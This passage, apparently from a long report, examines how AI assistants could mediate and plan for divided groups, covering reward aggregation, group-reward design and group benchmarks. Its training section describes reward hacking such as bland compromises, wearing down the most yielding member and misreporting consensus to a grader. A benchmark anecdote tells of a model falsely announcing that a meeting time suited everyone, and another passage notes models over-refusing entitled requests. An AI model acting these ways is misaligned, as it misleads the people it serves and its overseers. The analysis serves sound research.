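Some critics object to the whole idea. In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, Palomo Hernández (2025) argues that the Habermas Machine simplifies deliberation and gives humans a secondary role. BLOG@CACM's *Computation and Deliberation* calls for AI to support the human relationships that a discussion builds. Habermas himself told a German newspaper that the researchers had misunderstood his theory, according to *Habermas distances himself from Google's "Habermas Machine"* (2025). *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarizes the philosopher Volpe's version of this complaint, which is that Habermas never argued that people should steer a discussion toward consensus.

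For a team, the practical loss may be bigger than the philosophical one. If Owen and Hanna argue about the rule in person, Owen may learn what a softened controller looks like, and Hanna may learn the consequences of a missed date. If they both write privately to an assistant instead, each sees only the result.

Tessler, Evans and colleagues accept that private mediation does little to build trust or empathy, but reply that it also frees people from saying what others want to hear, and that participants often reported learning about other views. They also suggest that a human mediator could use the machine to prepare drafts. That is a sensible use, but the experiments don't show that the machine works better than a conversation, because the people who failed to converge without it had only read and rated each other's paragraphs and had no chance to ask or answer questions.

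Some newer systems leave more of the process to AI. In *Habermolt* (2026), each user has an AI representative that writes candidate statements and ranks everyone else's. Users can edit or withdraw what their representative has written, and the system then counts the rankings again. Simulated people may agree too easily, however. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, gave AI agents the starting answers of people in 100 real groups that had discussed a logic puzzle. The agents reached full consensus 34 to 44 percentage points more often than the people had. Political arguments may go differently, but an assistant shouldn't report that a group agrees just because its simulation of the group did.

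A small team does better to talk first, then have the assistant write a draft, then discuss it. Even an assistant that joins the conversation can push it toward closure. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, groups with a shared facilitator sent more messages about reaching consensus and coordinating, but not significantly more messages containing specific information.

### Whether the agreement lasts

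Tessler and colleagues surveyed people immediately before and after each session, so their results can't show whether anyone still agreed a month later. They found similar convergence in a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to resemble the UK population. The assembly met weekly for three weeks but discussed new questions each time.

In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026), people divided 100 points among the issues in a dispute according to how much each mattered to them, both before and after the session. The two allocations had a correlation of only 0.58. If priorities can shift that much during one session, they can presumably shift again after it.

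The best reply is that people can accept a text without being persuaded by it. Tessler and colleagues suggest that some participants endorsed a statement because the process seemed fair, even though they still disagreed with parts of the statement. That is enough for a launch rule, since Owen only has to follow it. But the agreement then depends on people trusting the process, and some don't trust AI in that role. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation that used AI, especially if they were already skeptical of the technology. A team should agree to use the assistant before it starts drafting. If time allows, the assistant can ask everyone again a few days later whether they accept the text, before the rule takes effect.

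### From strangers to a team or a family

The size of the groups suits real teams, and 15 minutes per question is fast enough for a team with a deadline. Private critiques should be useful too, although members of a group of five may guess who asked for a change.

The findings transfer poorly to groups whose members share a history, because the participants were mostly strangers discussing national politics, and a paragraph was enough to explain where they stood. In a family, "everyone helps with the dishes" may look neutral to an assistant but sound like an accusation to the one person who didn't help last week. Asking "is there a phrase here that would annoy you?" takes little time and may catch this.

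Members of a real group also have more reason to state their opinions strategically. The Habermas Machine relies on people giving sincere opinions, and Tessler, Evans and colleagues warn that repeated use may teach some of them how to manipulate it. The same could happen in a team that uses its assistant every week. A member could even address the model directly in their submission. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) lists test inputs of this kind, including one claiming that professors at Oxford and MIT have settled the matter and that the consensus statement should reflect their judgment. An assistant should treat such a passage as one member's opinion. It should also check factual claims, which the Habermas Machine doesn't do.

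Failing to agree had no consequences for groups in the experiments, but when a team fails to agree, its old practice usually continues. A member who prefers that practice can therefore keep it by rejecting every draft. The assistant can reduce this advantage by getting the group to agree beforehand on a limit to the number of rounds and on who decides if they reach it without agreement.

None of these studies followed a team or family that had to live under the text it accepted. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) comes close in subject. It had 38 students talk to an AI or a human mediator to prepare for a dispute between roommates over chores, guests and quiet hours. But the dispute was simulated, and the study measured things like trust and how ready the students felt. A proper test would have real housemates write a rule with an assistant's help, then check whether they were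 still following it three months later.

Until someone runs that test, the assistant shouldn't insist on complete agreement. It can write down what everyone accepts and say where they disagree. Tessler, Evans and colleagues also count such a text as common ground. For Ruth, it might write: "All five of us agree to promise shops a month, and to name the day once the overnight tests have passed. We disagree on whether one failure in 400 counts as a pass. Owen and Luis think it does, and Hanna thinks it doesn't. Marta and Devi have no view. Please decide by Friday."

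## Training an assistant to serve a divided group

Developers can use a prompt to ask for most of the behavior described so far. But a prompt can help some models and hurt others, as the seven rules for loyal negotiators did, so training the behavior into the model may work better. Ordinary preference training already has to handle one kind of disagreement, because the people who rate replies often want different things.

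### How a reward model averages its raters

Suppose 100 people compare a short reply with a detailed one, and 70 prefer the short one. Training a reward model means minimizing the average pairwise loss, which is −log σ of the preferred reply's score minus the other's. If *d* is the short reply's score minus the detailed reply's, the average is

*L*(*d*) = −0.7 · log σ(*d*) − 0.3 · log σ(−*d*).

This is lowest when σ(*d*) = 0.7, which makes *d* about 0.85. The reward model would learn the same gap if all 100 people had the same mild preference and each picked the short reply 70% of the time. The scores therefore can't show that 30 people wanted something else.

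The next stage of training can widen the gap. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes an idealized case in which training multiplies the original probability of each reply by exp(β*r*) and then rescales. β sets how strongly training favors high scores. If the model wrote both replies equally often before this stage, afterward it writes the short one 70% of the time when β is 1 and 99% when β is 5.

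With more than two replies, the averaging follows a familiar voting rule. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that the reward model ranks replies by their Borda count, which here means how often raters prefer a reply to a randomly chosen alternative. At the minimum of the loss, the scores satisfy

Borda(*y*) = the average of σ( *r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*) ) over the alternatives *z*.

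The right-hand side rises with *r*(*y*), so a reply with a higher Borda count must have a higher score. The proof assumes unlimited data and a model that can give each reply any score. Real reward models are more constrained, and Halpern and colleagues describe cases in which every rater prefers one reply to another but such a model scores the preferred reply lower.

The Borda count doesn't measure how much a reply matters to people. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions assistant whose customers mostly have high incomes. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, so training makes the assistant mention it less. If the information gives 10 points to the 20% who need it and takes 1 point from everyone else, mentioning it benefits people by an average of 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points, but it loses 80% of the comparisons.

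The rule also favors replies that are broadly acceptable over ones that some people love and others hate, which can give bland answers an advantage. Near-duplicate replies, which language models often produce, can also change the winner. In Ana's family, the beach has the highest Borda count of the three places. If the candidates also include three slightly worse versions of the lake plan, the lake wins by 16 points to 15, although nobody has changed their mind about the beach or the lake. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to replies that are similar to many others, but it requires someone to decide how similar is too similar.

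Some developers replace each rater's answer with the majority's answer before training, so the data no longer includes the preferences of the 30 people who wanted detail. The reward model then ranks each reply by how many other replies it beats in a majority vote.

As a remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that gives each reply a range of scores. In one version, each reply has a mean μ and a spread *s*, and training minimizes

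−log Φ( ( μ(*y⁺*) − μ(*y⁻*) ) / √( *s*(*y⁺*)² + *s*(*y⁻*)² ) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A wide spread is a sign that raters judge the reply differently. They tested the idea on data in which some comparisons were about helpfulness and others about harmlessness, without labels to tell the model which. An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful reply on 25% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot. A model that output a range, and judged each reply by nearly the lowest score in it, did so on 13%. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68%. For a shared plan, a wide spread could warn the assistant that people will disagree, but it wouldn't identify Dev as the person who loses.

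### Protecting a minority of raters

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, tried to represent the minority directly. Their method starts with several reward models. It assigns each rater to the model that best predicts that rater's choices, refits each model to its own raters, and repeats until the groups settle. It then trains the assistant to maximize

min over groups *u* of the expected reward *rᵤ*,

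with the usual penalty for moving too far from the original model. This is least misery applied to groups of raters.

They first tested a single reward model, using GPT-4 to play raters from two groups with different tastes. When the groups were equal in size, the reward model predicted the second group's choices 70% of the time. When the first group was ten times larger, that fell to 42%, which is worse than guessing. An assistant trained on data from the unequal groups beat the untrained model 55% of the time by the majority's standards and 45% by the minority's. With MaxMin, the figures were 58% and 60%.

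The minority gained here without making the majority worse off, which is encouraging, but the tastes may have been easy to reconcile. In a smaller experiment, one group wanted positive film reviews and the other wanted short ones, and a review can be both. Some preferences can't be combined this way, such as when part of a group wants a holiday at the lake and the rest want one at the sea.

In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues argue that developers should choose openly who gives feedback, what form it takes, and how to combine it. They give an example with 23 voters and three options in which the Borda count and two other standard voting rules each produce a different winner. They also point out that people who can't easily give feedback, such as small children, may need someone to represent them.

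Later work has made this agenda more precise and found limits to what comparisons can achieve. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) divides the best possible average utility by the average that the trained model achieves, to measure how much benefit training loses. According to Halpern and colleagues, *Nash learning* loses the least in the worst case. It drops the single score and looks for a mixture of replies that raters would not, on average, reject in favor of any other mixture. But it aims at average benefit and doesn't protect a minority. Three of the four people in Ana's family prefer the beach to each alternative, so Nash learning would choose the beach every time.

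According to the same survey, protecting the worst-off is difficult when each rater makes only one comparison, because a population that doesn't care looks the same as one split evenly between people with strong opposing preferences. Under some conditions, two comparisons per rater are enough to tell these populations apart. MaxMin-RLHF avoids the problem by tracking which comparisons came from the same rater, so developers who discard that information can't use the method.

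Other recent methods keep conflicting preferences separate. *LEMUR* (2026) fits one reward model per teacher. In a simulated control task with two goals, it kept over 90% of the return of a system trained on the true rewards, even when two teachers each put 90% of the weight on a different goal. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) trains a single model that adapts its replies to the weights it is given, which someone still has to supply.

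### Disagreeing raters and members who share a reply

These methods mostly address disagreement among raters about a reply to one user. Disagreement among group members who must share a reply is a different problem, and solving one problem may not help with the other.

If raters disagree about how long replies should be, a company can let each user choose, train a model for each type of user, or vary the replies so that every style appears sometimes. Personalizing the reply would give Ana's family four different holidays. Varying it would send some families to the beach and others to the city, but each family would still get one booking, which someone like Dev may hate.

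Raters are also different people from the group's members, usually strangers who are unaffected by the reply. If 70% of them like beaches, that is no reason to send Dev to one. Raters can usefully judge whether the assistant treated Dev fairly, though they may disagree about that too. A developer training an assistant for groups therefore has to combine the members' preferences within each example and, separately, the raters' judgments across examples. If both went into one score, the developer couldn't tell whether Dev lost because of his family's wishes or the raters' taste.

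### Data that records who wants what

An assistant can't learn to serve several people from examples that contain only one person. A useful example would record who wrote each message, what authority each person had, what they privately wanted and which result they accepted.

Existing datasets of group conversations mostly record who spoke and what they said. Wang, Xi and colleagues (2024) trained models on such conversations in *Multi-Party Supervised Fine-tuning of Language Models for Multi-Party Dialogue Generation*. Such training teaches a model to write a plausible next message for a given speaker. That could help an assistant distinguish the father's words from the daughter's, but a plausible message may still be unfair to one of them.

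Even the conversational gains aren't guaranteed. Hu, Cui and colleagues (2025) found in *Can MLLMs Generalize to Multi-Party dialog?* that fine-tuning on podcasts with several speakers improved models only marginally. Other data sets train or test narrower skills. *TIDES* (2026) fine-tunes models to predict who will speak next in a team meeting, and *GroupGPT* (2026) provides data on when an assistant should intervene in a group chat. None of this work trains a model on whether its output gave each member what they wanted.

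### Written rules and learned playbooks

Developers can also generate examples from a written list of principles. In constitutional AI, which Conitzer and colleagues describe, a model drafts a reply, critiques it against one of the principles, and revises it. A model then compares pairs of replies using the principles, and its choices train the reward model.

For a shared assistant, one principle could be "Before spending money, name every objection that a member has raised." The developer could generate each dispute twice, once with the mother asking and once with the father. Unless the parents' authority differs, the grader would prefer pairs of replies that recommend the same plan. This proposed use of the method would give raters a clear standard, but people would first have to agree on the principles, and a principle about fairness can hide the same choice between total benefit and least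 misery.

Researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities have tried learning the rules from real groups. Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to GUIDE the Group*, left the model itself unchanged and trained a *playbook*, a list of instructions that it reads. They began with 432 conversations in which groups of three debated a policy, divided money or chose a charity, each with an AI facilitator that followed an expert's prompt. The learning process then repeated four steps:

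1. One model read the transcripts, the participants' ratings and the results, and drew lessons from them.
2. Another edited the playbook accordingly.
3. A judge, which the researchers had calibrated against human annotators, compared the new playbook's next move with the old one's without knowing which was which.
4. The system credited or blamed the rules behind each move, and used the failures as lessons for the next round.

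The final playbook had 53 rules. Many are about when the facilitator should hold back, for example by staying silent during a rapid exchange. Others cover cases missing from the expert prompts, such as canceling an agreement that is no longer possible because someone has left.

In 462 new conversations, the learned facilitator spoke 25% less often than the expert-prompted ones. Average friction was lower, at 1.42 compared with 1.60 on a five-point scale, and members felt about equally heard. The share of groups that agreed unanimously on a charity was 84%, compared with 88%, a difference that could easily be chance. The two sets of groups took part in separate studies, so differences between the participants may explain some of the results. Still, this is the closest experiment to training an assistant for a group, and it used real people. However, the members wrote their own agreement, so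 the facilitator didn't learn to choose one plan for people with opposing wishes.

### Practicing on simulated members

Training on whole conversations requires far more of them than a company could easily collect from real families, so developers use user simulators. *SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) trained an assistant to write code and web pages with a simulated collaborator. The collaborator could see a finished version of the product, and the assistant had up to ten rounds to find out what the product should contain. On coding tasks, the assistant received a single score at the end, based on ten hidden tests.

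A single score makes it hard to tell which message helped. Zhou and colleagues therefore trained a *critic*, a second model that scores every turn and has access to the finished product, which the assistant never sees. This access lets the critic recognize a good question immediately, and the assistant learns from its scores. The method raised success rates by 6 percentage points compared with other ways of training over several turns.

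The same idea should work for a group. A critic with access to all the members' hidden preferences could credit the question that revealed the father's budget, even if the conversation later went wrong. But SWEET-RL involves only one collaborator, so its assistant never has to disappoint one person to satisfy another.

Newer work improves the simulators but still simulates a single user. *MIMESIS* (2026) trains a simulator, then freezes it and trains an assistant against it. *MultiSessionCollab* (2026) rewards an assistant for writing notes that capture the preferences one simulated user has revealed, without inventing any. The "group reward" in *MASCOT* (2026) scores a conversation among several AI speakers and one simulated user on qualities such as coherence and relevance, with no separate result for each member.

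The simulators needed for this training already exist in *GroupTravelBench* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a test that gives each simulated traveler a hidden table of things they must have, prefer, want to avoid or reject. Each traveler starts by stating one to three preferences and reveals more only if the assistant asks or a plan violates a strong preference. A group has about four travelers, and 77% of the tasks contain at least one conflict. Cheng and colleagues state that no current training framework addresses planning for several users.

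A developer could turn the test into training as follows:

1. A program gives each simulated member a hidden table of preferences, and some of them a role or a secret.
2. The assistant talks to them and produces one plan.
3. The program scores the plan for each member from the hidden tables and combines the scores into a reward.
4. The assistant tries the same task several times. Training makes its messages from attempts with above-average rewards more likely, and messages from the other attempts less likely.

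Cheng and colleagues have built most of the first two steps, and *MIMESIS* uses the fourth step for one user. Joining the steps is still a proposal, and it depends on the reward in the third.

### A reward for the whole group

With *uᵢ* for the score of member *i*, a simple reward is

*R* = *a* · (*u*₁ + *u*₂ + … + *uₙ*) + *b* · min(*u*₁, *u*₂, …, *uₙ*) − *c* · *Q* − *d* · *L*.

*Q* is the total number of times members have to read a question, so posting one question to four people counts as four. *L* is the number of private facts the output exposes to someone who shouldn't learn them. The consensus systems also predict a score for each member, but they use the scores to choose among drafts. Here the scores would be used to train the assistant across the whole conversation.

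The weights *a* and *b* trade total benefit against the worst-off member. For Ana's family, if *a* is 1 and nobody has asked or leaked anything, the rewards are:

| | Total | Lowest score | *R* if *b* = 0 | *R* if *b* = 1 | *R* if *b* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beach | 31 | 1 | 31 | 32 | 35 |
| Lake | 30 | 4 | 30 | 34 | 46 |
| City | 24 | 6 | 24 | 30 | 48 |

The same *b* protects Dev less in a bigger group, because the total grows with every member while there is still only one lowest score. Dividing the total by *n* fixes that.

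The weight *c* sets how much a plan must improve to justify taking up people's time. Suppose *b* is 1 and the assistant would choose the beach unless it learns how Dev feels. Asking him raises the reward from 32 to 34, so it is worthwhile if *c* is below 2.

The weight *d* trades usefulness against privacy. If *d* is 5, the assistant can raise its reward by revealing a secret whenever that improves the plan by 6 points. A developer could treat privacy as a fixed limit and give any leaking output the lowest possible reward. But the program should count only exposed facts as leaks and let the assistant use a constraint without revealing the reason for it. Otherwise the assistant may ignore what people tell it in confidence, and its plans will get worse. The program can also treat authority as a fixed limit, as Harness-MU does with the core goals of the highest-ranking users.

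Cheng and colleagues measure fairness differently, dividing the lowest member's score by the highest. That is reasonable for a test that reports several measures side by side, but risky as a reward. A plan that everyone scores 2 gets 100%, while the lake gets 44%, so an assistant could learn to raise its fairness score by making the happiest members less happy. Using the lowest score itself as the reward avoids this.

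The formula also assumes that a point means the same for everyone. A program can guarantee this for simulated members by giving them all the same scale, but not for real ones. Developers should therefore train with many values of *a* and *b*, tell the assistant which values apply, and let real groups choose the values. *Which Preferences to Train On?* suggests that a single model can learn to follow different weights, although the weights in that paper apply to one user's objectives.

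### How the training could go wrong

An assistant trained on a score will find ways to raise it that the developer didn't intend. Four of these ways seem especially likely when the assistant serves a group, and most of the countermeasures are untested.

The assistant may learn to write bland compromises such as "We'll find somewhere that works for everyone", which no simulated member dislikes. Preference training already favors replies that few people object to, and a term for the worst-off member strengthens this tendency. To counter it, the program can score what would happen under the plan instead of how the plan sounds. If the text doesn't settle where the family goes, each member gets the score for staying at home. Scoring outcomes is feasible for trips, since Cheng and colleagues already score finished itineraries by fixed rules, but scoring the effects of a vague office policy is much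 harder. The training tasks should also include some in which the halfway option is terrible and one side should get its way.

**Constant questions.** If the reward doesn't penalize questions, the assistant will ask about everything. The weight *c* discourages this, as does a limit on rounds, which Zhou and colleagues used with one user. Developers can also discourage questions too much. Liu and colleagues warn that their judge evaluated each decision separately and so rewarded restraint without accounting for the effect of a long silence. The reward should therefore cover the whole conversation, and some tasks should be possible to get right only by asking a quiet member.

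**Favoring the most insistent simulator.** Yang and colleagues warn that models without a clear rule for settling conflicts may favor assertive wording. Training could make this worse. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) found that rewards taken directly from a simulated user trained a better assistant than rewards from an outside judge. If this method were used for a group, a simulated member who complains loudly could pull the reward toward their side.

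The program can prevent this by fixing each member's scores before the conversation starts and varying their tone separately. It would run each dispute twice, swapping the forceful and mild members' tones in the second run, and penalize the assistant if its plan changed. *ProMediate* (2025) already gives simulated groups different styles of handling conflict, though it uses them to test mediators.

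An assistant can also put pressure on the people it serves. In GroupTravelBench, a traveler who agrees to a compromise gets a new preference table, and the program scores the plan against that one. This makes sense for judging whether an agent can settle a conflict. Used in training, though, this scoring would reward the assistant for wearing down whoever gives in most easily, since a father who stops insisting on a cheap holiday no longer counts as disappointed by an expensive one. A safer reward would score the plan against the original table and give only partial credit for concessions.

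**Hiding conflict from the grader.** If the grader reads only the final message, "Everyone is happy with the lake" may score higher than an honest account of Dev's objection. The grader should see the whole conversation and the hidden tables, as Zhou and colleagues' critic sees the finished product. Before it writes, the assistant can also fill in a private list of what each member wants, and a program can compare that list with the members' real preferences. GroupTravelBench does this, but its main measure counts only how many real preferences the agent found, so inventing extra ones doesn't lower the score. Adding *MultiSessionCollab*'s check for invented preferences would fix this.

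All of these safeguards depend on simulated members behaving like people. Liu and colleagues cite evidence that groups of language models behave differently from human groups and that simulated agents miss some dynamics of conflict, so they learned from real conversations. A sensible compromise would be to use simulators for most of the practice and real groups to correct the reward. If the program gives a plan a perfect score but a real member says the assistant ignored them, the developer should change the reward before training further.

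## Testing how an assistant treats a divided group

A developer who trains an assistant on a group reward also needs a separate test, because an assistant that has learned to exploit the reward will still score well on that reward. Two published benchmarks provide part of such a test. In Muses-Bench, the assistant has to follow rules about whose requests take priority. In GroupTravelBench, it plans trips for simulated travelers who want different things. Neither benchmark tests whether the result depends on who asked for it.

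### Following rules about whose request wins

Yang and colleagues built Muses-Bench around their weighted sum of everyone's utilities, which the assistant should maximize within the rules on authority and access. A test needs right answers, so they set the weights and rules themselves in three scenarios.

| Scenario | What the assistant does | Who comes first | What the scores measure |
|---|---|---|---|
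| Instructions | Chooses which users' requests to accept, and writes replies that satisfy them | In a conflict, whoever has more authority | How well it chooses requests, and how accurately it carries them out |
| Access | Guards a protected resource, such as a salary database | Anyone on the list for that resource | Leaks avoided, and legitimate requests served |
| Meetings | Asks people when they are free and finds a time | Nobody, since all required people count equally | How often the time suits everyone who has to attend |

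The score for choosing requests falls if the assistant accepts a request it should reject or rejects one it should accept. These are the results for six of the 26 models. The averages also include the two scores for access.

| | Choosing requests | Carrying them out | Meetings | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 80.1 | 90.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 69.4 | 87.0 |
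| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 64.8 | 85.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 68.5 | 83.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1 | 82.5 | 59.7 | 72.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.8 | 29.8 | 23.0 | 41.8 |

GPT-5.2 chose badly mostly because it was too strict, accepting only 46% of the requests it should have accepted. When models had to decide who could access information, those that rarely leaked it often refused people who were entitled to it. The same trade-off appeared in MuPPET's workplace chats.

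Meetings were the hardest scenario, and even GLM-5.3 failed at one in five. In one conversation, a participant named Rupert said that because of system maintenance he could only do 11:00 or 14:00 on Wednesday. Llama 3 70B booked 10:30 and announced that it had found a time that worked for him, so anyone who read only the announcement would think the group had agreed.

### How much of the difficulty comes from conflict

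When users' requests conflicted, accuracy in carrying them out fell from 94% to 91% for GLM-5.3, from 94% to 87% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 86% to 62% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

The conflict may not be the main cause for every model. In a control experiment with four models, Yang and colleagues presented the same requests one user at a time. Where requests conflicted, they included only the users whose requests should take priority.

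| Accuracy | Compatible requests, all users | Compatible requests, one user at a time | Conflicting requests, all users | Conflicting requests, one user at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91% | 87% | 74% | 67% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88% | 86% | 77% | 78% |
| GPT-4o mini | 67% | 61% | 50% | 56% |
| Qwen3-30B | 69% | 67% | 60% | 71% |

Even with the other users removed, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was about 21 points less accurate on requests taken from conflicts than on other requests, and GPT-5.2 was about 9 points less accurate. The requests from conflicts were probably harder to carry out. But conflict itself does seem to have made the two weaker models less accurate, since removing the other users raised their accuracy by 6 and 11 points.

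In one of three further experiments on the same four models, Yang and colleagues gave the highest authority to the person with the most junior job title, usually a junior employee or an intern, and told the model that authority came from owning the task. Three models did about as well as before, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 64%. A company that lets a junior engineer decide the design should therefore check that its assistant doesn't defer to the manager instead.

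In another test, the researchers added a written policy that listed everyone's role and authority and set out a procedure for conflicts. The policy raised Qwen3-30B's accuracy by 7 points and lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's by 6. GPT-5.2 gained 3 points and GPT-4o mini lost 4, but both changes could be due to chance. Developers shouldn't assume that a policy helps until they have tried it on the model that will use it.

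The biggest effect came from having a single organizer answer for everyone, with the participants and their calendars unchanged. Success rose by 15 to 32 percentage points, from 50–71% to 77–94%. Yang and colleagues conclude that keeping track of several independent people is the main difficulty. A real group could have one member collect everyone's constraints, but that person might not report them as accurately as the simulated organizer reported the calendars. For example, the mother might leave out the sea when collecting the family's wishes for August.

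Yang and colleagues say that they test "compliance with explicit multi-principal policies, not general preference aggregation". A high score therefore means that an assistant obeys a ranking that somebody has supplied. It doesn't show that the assistant would treat Ana, Ben, Cleo and Dev well, because nobody has ranked them. *Org-Agent* (2026), which uses the same benchmark, also notes that scoring in the conflict tasks focuses on the requests of the highest-authority users.

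### Planning trips for travelers who disagree

In GroupTravelBench, no group member outranks another, which makes it closer to the family's problem. Its 650 tasks cover groups of two to six people, from couples to three-generation families, visiting Chinese cities for up to a week.

Cheng and colleagues score each plan from the travelers' hidden preference tables. A plan gains 2 points for including something a traveler must have and 1 for something they would like. It loses 2 for including something they reject or for exceeding their budget, and 1 for including something they would rather avoid. It loses nothing for leaving out a must-have, so a plan that skips the temple a grandmother insisted on scores the same as if she had never mentioned it.

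The agent can deal with a conflict by asking one traveler to give something up. About 54% of the travelers are willing to compromise, each only a limited number of times. The agent has to recognize from a traveler's reply that they have agreed, because the program doesn't flag it. The agent can also split the group for part of the day. Splitting into *K* subgroups subtracts *K* − 1 points from the group's total. The penalty for two subgroups is therefore 1 point, which is small compared with the 2 points earned by getting one person to a must-see place. A family traveling mainly to be together would want a much larger penalty.

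With *uᵢ* for traveler *i*'s score and *n* travelers, the benchmark has four main measures:

| Measure | How Cheng and colleagues calculate it |
|---|---|
| Elicitation | The share of the travelers' preferences, after any compromises, that the agent recorded correctly |
| Utility | (*u*₁ + *u*₂ + … + *uₙ* − penalties for splitting) / *n* |
| Fairness | The lowest *uᵢ* divided by the highest |
| Validity | The share of plans that pass all nine checks on transport, lodging, timing and costs |

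A model judge also rates the conversation on five qualities, including how well the agent handled conflict. These are the results for five of the eight models tested:

| | Elicitation | Utility | Fairness | Validity | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 64.5% | 10.50 | 54.6% | 8% | 92.4% |
| Qwen3.6-Max | 31% | 9.67 | 52.2% | 7% | 57.6% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 30% | 8.81 | 45.5% | 11% | 62.2% |
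| GPT-5.1 | 31% | 7.19 | 47.9% | 1% | 84.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 22% | 5.72 | 47.9% | 0% | 24.4% |

No model scored above 54.6% on fairness or 11% on validity. The judge gave GPT-5.1 the second-highest score, although the model came fifth on utility. It used the most rounds of conversation and handled them well, but the travelers got mediocre trips. A developer who read only the conversations would probably overrate it.

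The poor validity scores have little to do with disagreement in the group. By far the most common error is failing to list the journey between two places in the same city, which travelers can usually work around by finding a taxi. DeepSeek-V4-Pro made this error about 22 times per plan.

Elicitation matters more here because an agent can't settle a conflict it hasn't discovered. Across four of the models, 67% of tasks ended without any successful compromise. Cheng and colleagues suggest this happened because the agents had learned too little about what people wanted and often made plans that sidestepped the conflicts they could see instead of resolving them.

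Newer models may do better on both benchmarks. Muses-Bench covers more recent models than GroupTravelBench, which has no scores for Anthropic's or Google's models. Neither includes GPT-6 Astra. The published scores are therefore a poor guide to how the best current assistants perform.

### Problems with the fairness ratio

The fairness ratio can favor a plan that is worse for everyone, particularly when scores are negative. Here are four plans for two people:

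| Scores | Fairness ratio | Lowest score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 100% | 1 | 2 |
| 4 and 8 | 50% | 4 | 12 |
| −2 and 4 | −50% | −2 | 2 |
| −6 and −2 | 300% | −6 | −8 |

The last plan is terrible for both people but gets the highest ratio. Scores in GroupTravelBench can be negative, since a plan can include several things that a traveler rejects. Cheng and colleagues give no rule for negative scores, or for when the highest score is zero and the ratio is therefore undefined. Because the published figures are averages over many tasks, a few extreme ratios could distort them.

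Travelers also differ in how many points they can earn. If one traveler's wishes are worth 5 points in total and another's are worth 15, a plan that grants every wish gets a ratio of only 5 to 15, or 33%.

The ratio also tends to fall as groups grow, even if the agent plans equally well, because a larger group is more likely to include both a low score and a high one. If each traveler's score were equally likely to be 4, 6 or 8, the average ratio would fall from 76% for two travelers to 54% for six. In the benchmark it falls from about 75% to about 35%, which Cheng and colleagues take as evidence that coordination gets much harder. But the larger groups also had longer trips to more cities. Coordination probably does get harder, but by less than the drop in the ratio suggests.

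Cheng and colleagues instructed the agents to maximize the total score, so an agent that gave up two points of that total to help the worst-off traveler would have disobeyed its instructions. The low fairness scores therefore don't show how fair a plan these models could write if someone asked for a fair one.

A better report would divide each person's score by the most they could have earned, then show both the average and the lowest result. A plan that grants every wish would then score 100% for both the traveler with 5 possible points and the one with 15. Dividing this way gives both travelers equal weight even if one cares much more about the trip, so the developer should state that assumption.

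### The swap test

Neither benchmark would detect an assistant that sides with whoever asks. The swap test would, because it changes only the requester, much as *ELEPHANT* presented the same conflict from both sides. In the family's chat, the test keeps the earlier messages the same and changes only who sends the last one, "Please write up what we should do in August."

Suppose the assistant recommends the cottage when the mother asks and the campsite near the coast when anyone else asks. Each person has scored both places from 0 to 10.

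| Who asks | Plan | Mother's score | Father's score | Daughter's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother | Cottage | 9 | 3 | 4 |
| Father | Campsite | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Daughter | Campsite | 5 | 6 | 5 |

The *requester's advantage* is the average, over all members *i*, of

*uᵢ*(plan when *i* asks) − *uᵢ*(average plan when someone else asks).

The mother gains 9 − 5 = 4 points by asking, the father gains 6 − 4.5 = 1.5, and the daughter gains 5 − 4.5 = 0.5. The average advantage is 2 points. If the plan didn't depend on who asked, the average advantage would be 0.

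Chance can also change the plan, since the models Du tested sometimes picked a different option when given the same prompt. The tester should run each version several times and compare how often the plan changes when the requester changes with how often it changes when the requester stays the same. Random changes help the requester about as often as they hurt, so they should cancel out in the average advantage.

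Some outputs should depend on who asks, such as the answer to "What do I still have to pack?" *GroupMemBench* (2026), a test of memory in group conversations, includes questions of this kind. Swap tests should therefore use requests about what "we" should do, in a chat that everyone reads. An advocate should fail the test, because its job is to favor one person. For the same reason, a good score on PrincipalBench, Li and Shi's test of loyalty to a single principal, is no evidence that an assistant can serve a family.

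The tester should also record whether the reply mentions the disagreement. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026), a controlled study of conflicting instructions, marks each reply as flagging the conflict, hedging or silent, separately from the choice the model made. A model may mention a conflict and still pick a side. An assistant that favors the mother but states the father's objection gives him a chance to respond.

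### Variations on the same dispute

Other irrelevant details can influence a plan, and the same method can test for this. The tester changes one detail, keeps what everyone wants the same, and checks whether the plan changes.

| Change | What stays the same | What a different plan would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Speaking order | The wording of every message | Speaking first or last gives someone an advantage |
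| Message length | Each person's position, reasons and evidence | People who write more have more influence |
| Names | Everything except two members' names, which trade places | The assistant treats people differently by sex or background |
| Tone | How much each person says the matter is worth to them | Insistent people have more influence |

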